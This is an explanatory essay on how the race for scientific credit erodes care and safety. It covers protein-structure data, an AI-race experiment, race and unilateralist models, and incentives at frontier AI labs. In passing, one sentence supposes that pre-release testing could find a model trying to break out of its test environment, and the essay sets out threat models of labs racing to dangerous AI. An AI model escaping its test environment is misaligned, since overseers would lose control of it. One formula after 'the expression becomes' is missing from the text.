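P is the potential and Q(m) is the quality after time *m*. The probability of finishing first is π, the first finisher's share of the credit is *a*, and the second finisher's share is *b*. The term e^(−rm) makes later rewards worth less. Working longer raises Q but lowers π, and the scientist should stop when the gain in quality no longer makes up for the greater chance of finishing second and the longer wait.

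The best working time is shorter when the winner's share is much larger than the loser's, when a rival is likely to exist, and when rivals tend to start at about the same time. Frontier labs seem to meet the last condition, if Amodei is right that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Potential, P, multiplies the whole expression, so it has no direct effect on the best time to stop. A scientist who was certain of having no rivals would take as much care over a famous protein as over an obscure one. But a project with high potential offers more credit, so both scientists invest more in starting it and each becomes more likely to face a rival. The higher chance of a rival leads them to spend less time on the project, which lowers the quality of the work. Hill and Stein therefore predicted that scientists would do their most careless work on the questions they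 considered most important.

The scientists in the model want only credit. Hill and Stein acknowledge an older view that scientists work for the pleasure of solving puzzles. Real scientists presumably want both, so they probably respond to competition less strongly than the model predicts.

### A simplified version

A simplified version, which leaves out much of Hill and Stein's model, makes the trade-off easier to calculate. Suppose that the winner takes all the credit, that a reward is worth as much next year as today, and that everyone has already started. After working for time *m*, a scientist has a result of quality 1 − e^(−m), which rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. Rivals finish at an average rate λ, so the chance that none has finished by time *m* is e^(−λm). The scientist's expected credit is proportional to

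e^(−λm) · (1 − e^(−m))

The first factor falls as time passes and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(−m) = λ/(1 + λ), so the quality at the best stopping time is 1/(1 + λ).

If time is in years, λ = 0.2 means that a rival finishes about once every five years. The scientist then works for about 1.8 years and reaches a quality of 0.83. At λ = 1, a rival finishes about once a year, and the scientist stops after 0.7 years at a quality of 0.50. Five times as much competition cuts the working time by about 60% but the quality by only 40%, because the last months of work improve the result least. These numbers only illustrate the trade-off. The formula breaks down without rivals, because the scientist would never stop working. The full model avoids this because rewards are worth less the later they come.

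### Haste in the Protein Data Bank

Testing the idea requires a field where outsiders can judge how carefully scientists worked, separately from how interesting the result was. Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, is unusually suitable. A team grows a crystal of a protein, fires X-rays at it and builds a model of the atoms to fit the pattern the X-rays make. The team can usually improve the result by spending longer on the crystal or the model. Since the late 1990s, most journals and funders have required scientists to deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

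Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures, each the first released for its protein. They combined three measures of quality: how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the model fits data that the team set aside for checking, and how many parts of the protein bend at implausible angles. The archive calculates or validates these measures, so scientists cannot inflate them.

Hill and Stein measured a project's potential by predicting how many citations the structure would receive in its first three years. They based the prediction on facts that scientists would have known in advance, such as the type of protein, the species it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explains only about 18% of the variation in citation rank, so it is a rough guide to what scientists thought a project was worth.

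They then compared structures near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) with those near the bottom (the 10th), using data on 16,215 structures from university and industry labs. High-potential structures were about 60% more likely (about 10% versus 6%) to be in a late race, in which a second team had already deposited the same structure when the first team's became public. Teams working on high-potential structures also took about two and a half months less to get from X-ray data to a deposited structure, which typically takes 1.8 years.

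The quality of the high-potential structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would take an average structure to about the 24th percentile. The difference can matter for drug design, because about 35% of the structures from university and industry labs were too blurred to use for it, by a threshold that Hill and Stein take from earlier research.

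The quality gap shrank by only about a tenth when Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of each structure, a strong predictor of difficulty, so it probably doesn't exist mainly because important proteins are harder to solve. Nor does it seem to exist mainly because careless scientists are drawn to glamorous proteins. Among structures from the same lab head, quality was still about half a standard deviation lower for the high-potential ones. The difference in time was smaller in this comparison and no longer statistically clear, but time is the weaker measure because the archive does not record how long a team spent growing its crystals.

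### Credit, curiosity or money

Scientists who had less reason to race offer the most useful comparison for separating the motives. Structural-genomics groups are publicly funded teams that try to map as many kinds of protein shape as possible. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs, so they seem to care much less about being first.

Quality also fell with potential in the structural-genomics groups, but less steeply. When Hill and Stein analysed both kinds of lab together, quality dropped by about 0.26 standard deviations between the 10th and 90th percentiles of potential in these groups, compared with 0.65 in the other labs. The structural-genomics groups also spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, whereas the other labs spent less time on them. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two drops in quality, about 0.4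 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate because the structural-genomics groups may have felt some competition too.

This is the best evidence from the archive that rewards for being first matter, but it does not fully separate the effect of credit from that of money. The other labs include companies as well as universities. One of the main structural-genomics organisations describes itself as less influenced by "personal, institutional or commercial gain", so its scientists may have felt less of both pressures. Comparing structural-genomics groups with university labs alone would be more informative.

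Another of Hill and Stein's tests has the same limitation. Human proteins are no more complex than proteins from other species, but they attract more rivals. The extra competition was associated with about two months less work and with quality 0.2 standard deviations lower. But researchers compete to study human proteins largely because of their medical uses, which can bring profits as well as citations.

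The structural-genomics groups also show that fast work doesn't have to be careless. They finished more than a year sooner than other labs on average, with equal quality on obscure proteins and better quality on important ones. They saved much of that time by not writing papers. They also had larger teams and worked on simpler proteins.

Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine a project with some preliminary results. They told a randomly chosen half that another team was almost certainly working on something very similar, and the other half that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, and the others said 17. The difference must come from the rival rather than from curiosity, because both groups had the same answer to look forward to.

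Their plans for checking the work changed much less. Respondents chose from a list of six precautions, such as repeating the main experiments, reviewing the analysis and proofreading the paper. Those who expected a rival scored 3.4% lower overall, and between 5% and 10% lower on repeating the main experiments and running extra ones. If these answers are accurate, most of the time scientists save in a race doesn't come from their checks. But it is easy to promise care in a survey, and only 309 of the roughly 3,000 biologists who received this one completed it.

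Hill and Stein also surveyed scientists in other fields, from ecology to condensed-matter physics, and received 8,237 complete responses in all. In every field, people who expected a rival planned to finish sooner, and in most they planned fewer checks. The survey did not cover computer science, but the pattern is broad enough that AI researchers probably rush in similar ways, though how much is unknown.

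### What the loser of a race loses

How much a scientist should hurry depends on how much they would lose if a rival published first. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein measured this loss using 1,611 races from 1999 to 2017. In each race, at least two teams had deposited the same structure before either could see the other's. Because all the teams had completed the work, later differences in how they fared probably reflect the order in which they published. Hill and Stein also found that the winner was hard to predict from factors such as the scientists' ability or the fame of their universities, which makes these factors less likely to explain the differences.

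The losers did suffer, though far less than they would if the winner took everything. They were 2.6% less likely to publish and nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. Their papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners' papers, or 44% of the two papers' combined total. Five years later, scientists on losing teams were about 2% less likely to be publishing in the life and medical sciences.

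Newcomers lost the most, with 34% fewer citations to their later work than comparable scientists on winning teams. The gap for experienced researchers was 16%. Junior researchers may therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. In many labs they also do much of the practical work, so their haste could matter more than their supervisors' caution.

Citations depend on a lab's reputation as well as on which lab was first. When a prestigious lab beat an obscure one, it received 65% of the two papers' citations, but an obscure lab that beat a prestigious one received only 46%.

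The journal a paper appears in accounts for much of the loser's penalty. When Hill and Stein compared papers in the same journal, the difference in citations fell to 4%. According to their 2023 draft, 90% of the scooped papers that appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell* were already under review when the rival's structure came out. Editors apparently reject most papers that arrive later. Some journals have promised to stop doing this.

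The length of the delay also mattered. According to the draft, papers whose structures came out within a month of each other received equal numbers of citations, while papers delayed by eight months received about 50% fewer. Some teams chose to delay, perhaps because their work had problems, so the delay may not have caused all of the difference. Still, a biologist who lost a race because of a three-week safety review might have lost very little credit.

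Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had submitted a paper, then compared their expectations with the records in the archive. The scientists expected much worse outcomes than the records showed.

| | Scientists' estimate | Measured in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
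| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

Scientists overestimate both the chance of a loss and its size, and the two errors multiply. A scientist who sees a 27% chance of losing 59% of the citations expects an average loss of about 16%. The measured figures give an average loss of about 0.6%, roughly one twenty-fifth as much. The scientists in Hill and Stein's model know the true chance that they have a rival, so actual scientists may hurry more than the model predicts.

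The measured 3% probably understates the risk of slowing down, however. It covers only the months after a team has submitted its paper, when most of the work is over. It also describes scientists who were already hurrying, and one who took an extra six months while everyone else kept racing would presumably face a greater risk. But scientists exaggerate the risk of losing, so simply giving them accurate figures might persuade some that they have time to take more care.

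Teams that had not yet deposited their own structure when they learned they had been beaten took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that had already deposited theirs. They also added more structures to their papers and wrote more about what the protein does. They had a new reason to do this, since they now needed something the winner had not published. Even so, many scientists evidently could do slower and more thorough work once they could no longer be first.

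### Mistakes that nobody can repair

Scientists can usually repair a hasty protein structure. Other scientists solved many of the poor structures again, and these improved versions closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average. It was also expensive, because the second team usually had to start again with a new crystal.

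Hill and Stein estimate the cost of this repeated work at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. The low figure is based on $80,000 for each of about 19,000 structures that a later team fully improved. The high figure is based on $160,000 for each of about 55,000 repeated structures, whether or not they were better than the originals. Some scientists would have repeated these structures without a race, so the high figure probably overstates the cost of haste. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

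These sums measure waste but not hazard. Nobody can undo the escape of a virus or the release of a model's weights by doing the work again. If haste leads to an irreversible accident, the loss could exceed any that Hill and Stein calculated, even if the effect on care is as small as the one they found. They did not measure accidents or injuries, so their results do not show whether scientists have more of them when racing to be first.

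Hill and Stein's closest example is the trials of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, in which the company accidentally gave some volunteers half a dose. They say the error probably arose from extreme time pressure, and scientists told reporters that it had weakened their confidence in the results. Although the experiment was on people, the damage Hill and Stein describe is to the evidence, not to the volunteers. The pressure came from the pandemic and commercial competition as well as any wish for scientific credit.

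Haste could reduce safety more than it reduces quality, because safety checks may bring a scientist no reward. Spending another month improving a protein structure produces a better paper, but a scientist may get nothing for spending that month making sure that an experiment cannot hurt strangers. In the simplified model, a check that takes time *t* and adds nothing to quality multiplies the expected credit by e^(−λt). A three-week check reduces the expected credit by about 1% when a rival finishes once every five years and by about 6% when one finishes every year, so someone who wanted only credit would skip it in both cases.

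Few scientists are so single-minded, and even a small concern for others can outweigh a loss of this size. In the earlier example of a risky AI experiment, the researcher expected credit worth 0.5, so a 6% loss is 0.03. Skipping checks doubled the probability of harm, which added 1 to the expected harm, even with harm to other people counted at only a thousandth of its full weight. A researcher who understood this would wait. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that the wish for credit is most dangerous when researchers think a check is unlikely to find anything, or when they greatly overestimate how much they would lose by finishing second.

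Scientists also have selfish reasons to be careful. A serious accident could injure the researchers, close the lab and end the project, which would lose them far more credit than a short delay. Universities and governments also require some checks. These protections work best for familiar hazards, such as a toxic chemical or a known virus, and less well when nobody knows what a new system can do, as with a much stronger AI model.

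Hill and Stein say their model applies to a field only if researchers agree on which projects are promising, finishing second carries a real penalty, and extra time reliably improves the work. Frontier labs probably meet the first condition, since several are trying to build the same kinds of system. The penalty for finishing second is harder to judge, because a lab may lose customers as well as credit, and the figures from structural biology cover only credit.

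The third condition is the least certain to hold for safety work. A longer wait helps only if researchers know which tests to run and are willing to act on the results. With three more weeks of testing, they might find that a model tries to break out of its test environment, or they might miss the behaviour that later causes harm because nobody thought to look for it. Where useful tests exist, their timing matters more than it does in work on protein structures. Biologists can improve a poor structure years after publishing it, but a lab has to find a dangerous ability before the model has a chance to use it.

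## How rivals and numbers weaken a group's caution

Hill and Stein's model follows a scientist who decides alone when to stop checking. A field contains many teams, and together they can take more risk than most of them want. A careful team may cut corners because it expects a careless rival to win otherwise. Sometimes nearly every team holds back, but a single team that goes ahead is enough to cause harm. An experiment with human players gives some evidence of how a rival affects caution. The arguments about the number of teams are mostly mathematical.

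### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to act for a company racing towards "technological supremacy". In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe, which moved their company forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Against a Safe opponent it paid 2.4 units, compared with 1 for Safe, and against an Unsafe opponent it paid 2, compared with 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players couldn't know in advance when the race would end. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

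Players who made Unsafe moves and won or tied the race risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it, while losers faced no setback. The probability of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Under these rules, both players do much better if both always choose Safe than if both always choose Unsafe, but a player almost certainly loses by being the only one to stay Safe. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If both always choose Unsafe, they also tie, but each can expect only 27.2 units at a maximum risk of 60%, or 6.8 at 90%. If one player chooses Unsafe just once and the other never does, the first wins outright and can expect about 99 units even at a maximum risk of 90%, while the other gets 8.6.

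Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and expected people's general taste for risk to predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round onwards, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels. To measure taste for risk, the experimenters asked each player to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble did not detectably predict Unsafe play.

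The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The lower risk may explain the difference, but this group also had a different mix of nationalities. About 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they searched for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest statistical model, this raised the odds of an Unsafe choice about 1.8 times (coefficient 0.607) for players who had just chosen Safe themselves. For such a player who was otherwise equally likely to choose either move, the chance of choosing Unsafe would rise from 50% to about 65%. The preregistered model, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others overall, gives a smaller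 increase in the odds of about 1.3 times, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This was barely significant in one full model (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, being further behind slightly lowered the estimated odds.

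If these patterns are real, people may take risks more because of their position than their temperament. A lab's cautious hires could still take risks once a rival did. But a single choice between gambles is a crude measure of temperament, and players who chose Unsafe first also tended to choose it later, which may reflect some lasting differences between people.

The experiment differs greatly from work in an AI lab. The players were not AI researchers, and they competed for money rather than knowledge or scientific credit. They risked only their own payoff, so the setback resembles the risk of a project failing more than the risk of harming others. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more carefully people would have acted alone. The players could also see exactly what their opponent had just done, whereas a lab often has to guess how much safety work its rivals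 are skipping. Finally, each move depends on all the earlier ones, so the analysis cannot prove that one Unsafe move caused the next.

The experiment also had only two players per race. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game in groups of up to five. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with group size. But some models tracked the race poorly, so their play is a doubtful guide to how human teams would behave.

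### What more teams do to a race

An older mathematical model gives a reason to expect that the number of competitors affects their caution. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

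In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. They use *e*, which they call enmity, to represent hostility between teams, but it can also describe scientists' motives. It is close to 0 for someone moved only by curiosity and close to 1 for someone who only wants to be first. When *e* is 0, every team chooses complete safety.

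The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* · *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s · e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e · n)

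or at complete safety if this formula gives more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but the advantage of skimping on safety stays the same. Each team therefore chooses less safety.

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities usually makes matters worse. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when *e* = 1 and μ = 2:

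| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak compensates by cutting safety. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the danger comes from close races. The leader's safety then equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more allows complete safety. If Amodei is right that American companies have only small leads over one another, AI labs are closer to the dangerous case.

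Extra teams can also reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters far more than skimping on safety, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster, from about 1.3% to 0.5% at μ = 10 and *e* = 1. This is because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

Later models contradict the finding that information is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the competitor with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a weaker competitor sometimes wins. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead is nearly certain to decide the race. Some rivals learn that they are far apart and compete less hard, which usually outweighs the harm done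 when others learn that they are close.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other, where a disaster would end both firms' profits. In this model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Information has two effects, which may explain why the models' results differ. Knowing that a rival is close gives a firm a reason to hurry, but a firm gains less from speeding up if its rival can detect it quickly.

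Fudenberg and Koh also find that selfish firms can restrain themselves. If the hazard is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be stable, and if the hazard is high enough, it is no longer stable for both to race. But firms whose eagerness leads them to underestimate the hazard could race when an accurate estimate would have held them back.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off, because a firm that stopped would still be exposed to a disaster caused by the others.

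Rivals also limit what one cautious lab can achieve. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that each get the full benefit of arriving early but count only their own share of the danger. Gan assumes that three racing labs would take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months. If only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals slow down less than they would under a common limit, and risk falls much less. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, and the prize in the model is commercial. Scientific credit would presumably have a similar effect, but no experiment has measured how strong it is.

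### When one team is enough

Adding people who can act can be dangerous even when they aren't competing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents who all want what is best for everyone but disagree about whether some action would be good. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic agent decides for all. The average estimate of the action's value may be accurate, but the highest is usually too high, and it rises as more people make estimates. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

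Suppose 20 teams could each run an experiment that would do more harm than good. Each misjudges it and goes ahead with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. The probability that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is 64%. In general, it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

for *N* teams that each go ahead with probability *p*. On average 19 of the 20 teams judge correctly, and yet the experiment probably happens. With 10 teams the figure is 40%, and with 50 it is 92%.

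Real teams are not independent. AI labs hire from the same universities and read the same papers, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 teams always reached the same decision, the probability of any going ahead would be only 5%. But rivalry increases the risk, because once one team goes ahead, the others have a reason to follow.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example from the history of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the weapon worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought such secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism from what they could find and published it. They were not competing to build a bomb and believed they were serving the public, but their decision to publish overrode the decisions of everyone who had kept quiet.

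### How motives widen the spread

The curse depends on how much teams differ, both in their motives and in their estimates of the danger. Suppose the teams' estimates of the experiment's value follow a bell curve centered on the true value, with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1.645, each team has a 5% chance of thinking the experiment's value is positive, as in the example above.

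Now suppose the teams also differ in how badly they want the answer or the credit, though the average team is no more eager than before. If motives vary as much as estimates do, the combined standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. Each team's chance of going ahead rises from 5% to 12%, and the chance that at least one does rises from 64% to 93%. The risk depends on how eager the keenest teams are, so a survey showing that the typical researcher is cautious would offer little reassurance.

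Curiosity or ambition that everyone shares has a different effect, because a general bias towards optimism raises the risk even when there is only one agent, as Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas point out in an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013). In the example, if eagerness added 0.5 to every team's estimate, the chance that at least one went ahead would again be about 93%.

Sharing information narrows the differences between teams' estimates. If it halved the spread and the teams all had the same motives, each team's chance of going ahead would fall to about 0.05%, and the chance that any of the 20 went ahead would be about 1%. But teams that agree on the facts can still differ in how much they want to be first. If their motives varied as widely as before, sharing information would lower the chance that any team went ahead only from 93% to 77%. Sharing can also be impossible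 when the information itself is dangerous, such as a method for making a virus more contagious.

Deference works better when people have different motives. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a vote, a law or some other agreed procedure, which they call "comply in action, defy in thought". If each of the 20 teams had a 12% chance of favouring the experiment, the chance that a majority would favour it would be about 1 in 200,000.

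A vote protects less well when the voters share a bias. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to carry it out. A vote among those who can run the experiment would then leave out many of its critics. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone the project would affect, though outsiders may lack the knowledge to judge it.

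Teams that cannot communicate can still allow for the unilateralist's curse by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, each of four agents does best to go ahead only if its estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. If the other three have held back, the fourth has probably overestimated the benefits.

### Is acting alone usually bad?

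Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues admit that following their advice in the past might not have made the world better. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, uses this admission to argue against them.

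Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone rebels better than the failures. They also argue that scholars were once so deferential to authority that encouraging them to act alone was useful, but that modern science needs this less because "honors and prizes are won based on claims to originality and precedence". If they are right, rewards for being first have weakened the deference that used to offset the unilateralist's curse.

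Institutions can also restrain risk-taking. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should usually pass the drug on, because later trials exist to catch side effects. The curse is most serious for rare but extreme harms, in weakly regulated areas and with new technologies, where these safeguards are missing.

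Armstrong's example of a rare but extreme harm is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. When critics challenged this research, the scientists tended to rely on ordinary safety reviews, often by people with similar priorities, and on general arguments for pursuing knowledge. They also defended their own projects. Armstrong considers this natural in a competitive profession but inadequate for a hazard of that size. He thought all three conditions would apply to future AI, though not to the AI of 2016. That exception is hard to defend now that some employees of frontier labs doubt that their companies can safely release their strongest models.

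## Whom AI labs attract and how they reward discovery

Whom the labs hire matters if the danger from many teams depends on the most eager team. Suppose that one AI researcher in ten is exceptionally eager to solve the field's hardest problems, and that these people are three times as likely as others to join a frontier lab. They would then make up a quarter of its staff, even before the lab offers any bonuses or promotions.

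Beliefs about danger can also affect who works at AI labs. Researchers who think the work is too hazardous are more likely to turn down a job or resign, so those who remain tend to worry less. This selection is far from complete, since more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and some people join a lab because they hope to make its work safer.

### Motives and patents

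Sauermann and Cohen (*What Makes Them Tick?*, 2010) studied how company scientists' motives relate to their success. They used a US government survey of 1,707 people with doctorates who did research, development or design at for-profit firms. In 2001, respondents rated how important seven features of a job were to them, from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). Intellectual challenge had the highest average, 3.75, followed by independence and salary. In 2003, the same people reported how many US patent applications had named them as inventors in the previous five years.

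Sauermann and Cohen averaged people's ratings of how much they cared about challenge and independence, and found that a score one standard deviation higher went with 19% more patent applications. Rating salary one standard deviation more important went with 15.9% more. When they compared people within the same firm, the estimate for salary fell by almost half, while the estimate for challenge and independence fell by only about a sixth. A love of hard problems therefore seems to matter whatever the employer's policies.

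People who worked longer hours had more patents, but their hours did not explain the effect of motives. Sauermann and Cohen suspect that motives change which projects people choose or how they think about those projects, though their data could not test either idea. If motives affect which projects people choose, an AI lab full of people who love hard problems would run more experiments than other labs, and different ones.

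Among people in basic and applied research, by contrast, a wish for job security one standard deviation stronger went with roughly 10% fewer patent applications. There was no clear effect among people in development and design, or in the sample as a whole. Sauermann and Cohen suggest that people who worry about their jobs may choose safer and less significant projects.

"Safer" here means less likely to fail. Someone who fears losing a job might also avoid hazards, because an accident could close the lab. Or they might keep quiet about a hazard to avoid trouble with a manager. Rotblat thought the second kind of fear had stopped some of his colleagues from leaving Los Alamos. Patent counts cannot show which effect is stronger, because they measure output, and a prolific inventor may endanger nobody.

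The survey also did not ask about the wish for credit. The closest item was opportunities for advancement. Neither that nor the wish to contribute to society had a detectable relationship with patents. Intellectual challenge is only an approximate measure of curiosity, because a person can enjoy a difficult problem without caring much about the answer. Since the patent count began before the 2001 ratings, success could have shaped some people's motives, but Sauermann and Cohen found no sign of this. Motives were fairly stable, with 77% of people giving challenge the same rating in both years.

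Sauermann and Cohen found that motives differed systematically between firms, as selection would produce, but the employer explained only a small share of the differences between people. They also point out that managers find creative work hard to observe and often know less about a problem than the scientists do, so firms leave many decisions to the scientists. If an AI lab leaves decisions about a risky experiment to its researchers, their private motives can affect how much hazard the lab accepts.

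### What scientists will give up to publish

In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) found that doctoral students who preferred jobs in industry had a weaker "taste for science" than those who preferred universities, and cared more about salary and access to resources.

Frontier labs may be an exception, because several began as research organisations. Sifted quotes a description of the early premise of DeepMind, now part of Google: "you'd only be researching, it wouldn't be about making money". AI researchers can also care about resources out of curiosity, since those who want to study the most capable systems may have to work for a company that owns one.

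Job offers can show how much pay scientists would give up to satisfy some of these wishes. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern compared the offers that individual postdoctoral biologists had received, and found that jobs which let them take part in open science tended to pay less. Comparing offers between people would have hidden this trade-off, because the most able scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom.

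A scientist who accepts a lower salary to be able to publish probably wants more than the answer, which they could find without publishing. But credit isn't the only other reason to accept less pay, because publishing also helps other people and keeps a university career possible.

Later work found that many scientists would not accept lower pay in order to publish. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering about to look for jobs. Some would hardly give up publishing for any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would do so for no extra pay. People who cared more about recognition from their peers or about contributing to society wanted more pay to give up publishing, and those who cared more about money wanted less. Roach and Sauermann, in *The Price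 of Silence*, found similarly wide differences among 1,400 junior life scientists.

Pay gaps between universities and companies can also overstate how much researchers give up to work in academia. According to *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016), the gap shrinks from 28% to 13% after adjusting for differences between the people who choose each career.

This evidence suggests that a lab that restricts publication would attract people who care less about public credit and would have to pay others more to stay. Those others may include its most valuable recruits. In Sauermann and Roach's survey, people who rated their own ability highly or had trained at top institutions wanted more pay to give up publishing, and they wanted higher salaries even in jobs that allowed it. Like the patent study, this research measures what scientists want and earn, not how much danger they accept.

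### Credit inside a frontier lab

AI researchers used to earn credit mainly by publishing papers, in companies as well as universities. According to Sifted, DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, more than Microsoft or Stanford.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to the report, as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing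 "the transformer papers", which described the design behind most of today's language models.

Google's reason was commercial, so this is an unusual case of market competition working against the wish for credit. The company's priorities have continued to shift. A Financial Times analysis from July 2026, cited in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, found that Google had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors within the past year. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and helped win a Nobel Prize.

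Researchers can also earn credit by launching a model or setting a record on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, though much of the public attention goes to the company. Some researchers announce results themselves. During the football World Cup final in July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted on social media that he had used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, notes that Alpöge posted this before any preprint appeared and that the post had more than 39 million views by 27 July.

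Standing among colleagues may matter even more. In the Axios newsletter *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026), Maria Curi described a small group of elite researchers with extraordinary influence inside OpenAI and other leading companies. Some are among the best-paid and most sought-after scientists in the world, and any deal their companies make to limit AI may need their support. A reputation at a frontier lab can therefore bring influence as well as pay. It can also bring access to the computing power a researcher needs for the next discovery.

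This influence can favour caution. The researchers Curi describes have challenged their executives during what she calls a safety crisis. They can do this partly because the companies cannot easily replace them. People who earned credit by making AI more capable may later have their warnings taken more seriously.

### Whether secrecy slows the rush

A delay before publication might seem to remove the reason to hurry. The simplified model of a race suggests otherwise. In that model, a scientist who works for time *m* receives credit proportional to e^(−λm) · (1 − e^(−m)), where λ is the rate at which rivals finish. If the company holds every paper for a further time *T*, and a rival who publishes during the delay takes all the credit, the expression becomes

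An embargo reduces expected credit by the same proportion however long the scientist works, so it does not change the best time to stop. A six-month embargo reduces expected credit by about 10% if a rival finishes once every five years and by about 39% if one finishes every year. A smaller reward gives researchers slightly less reason to begin a risky experiment, but those who begin have just as much reason to rush.

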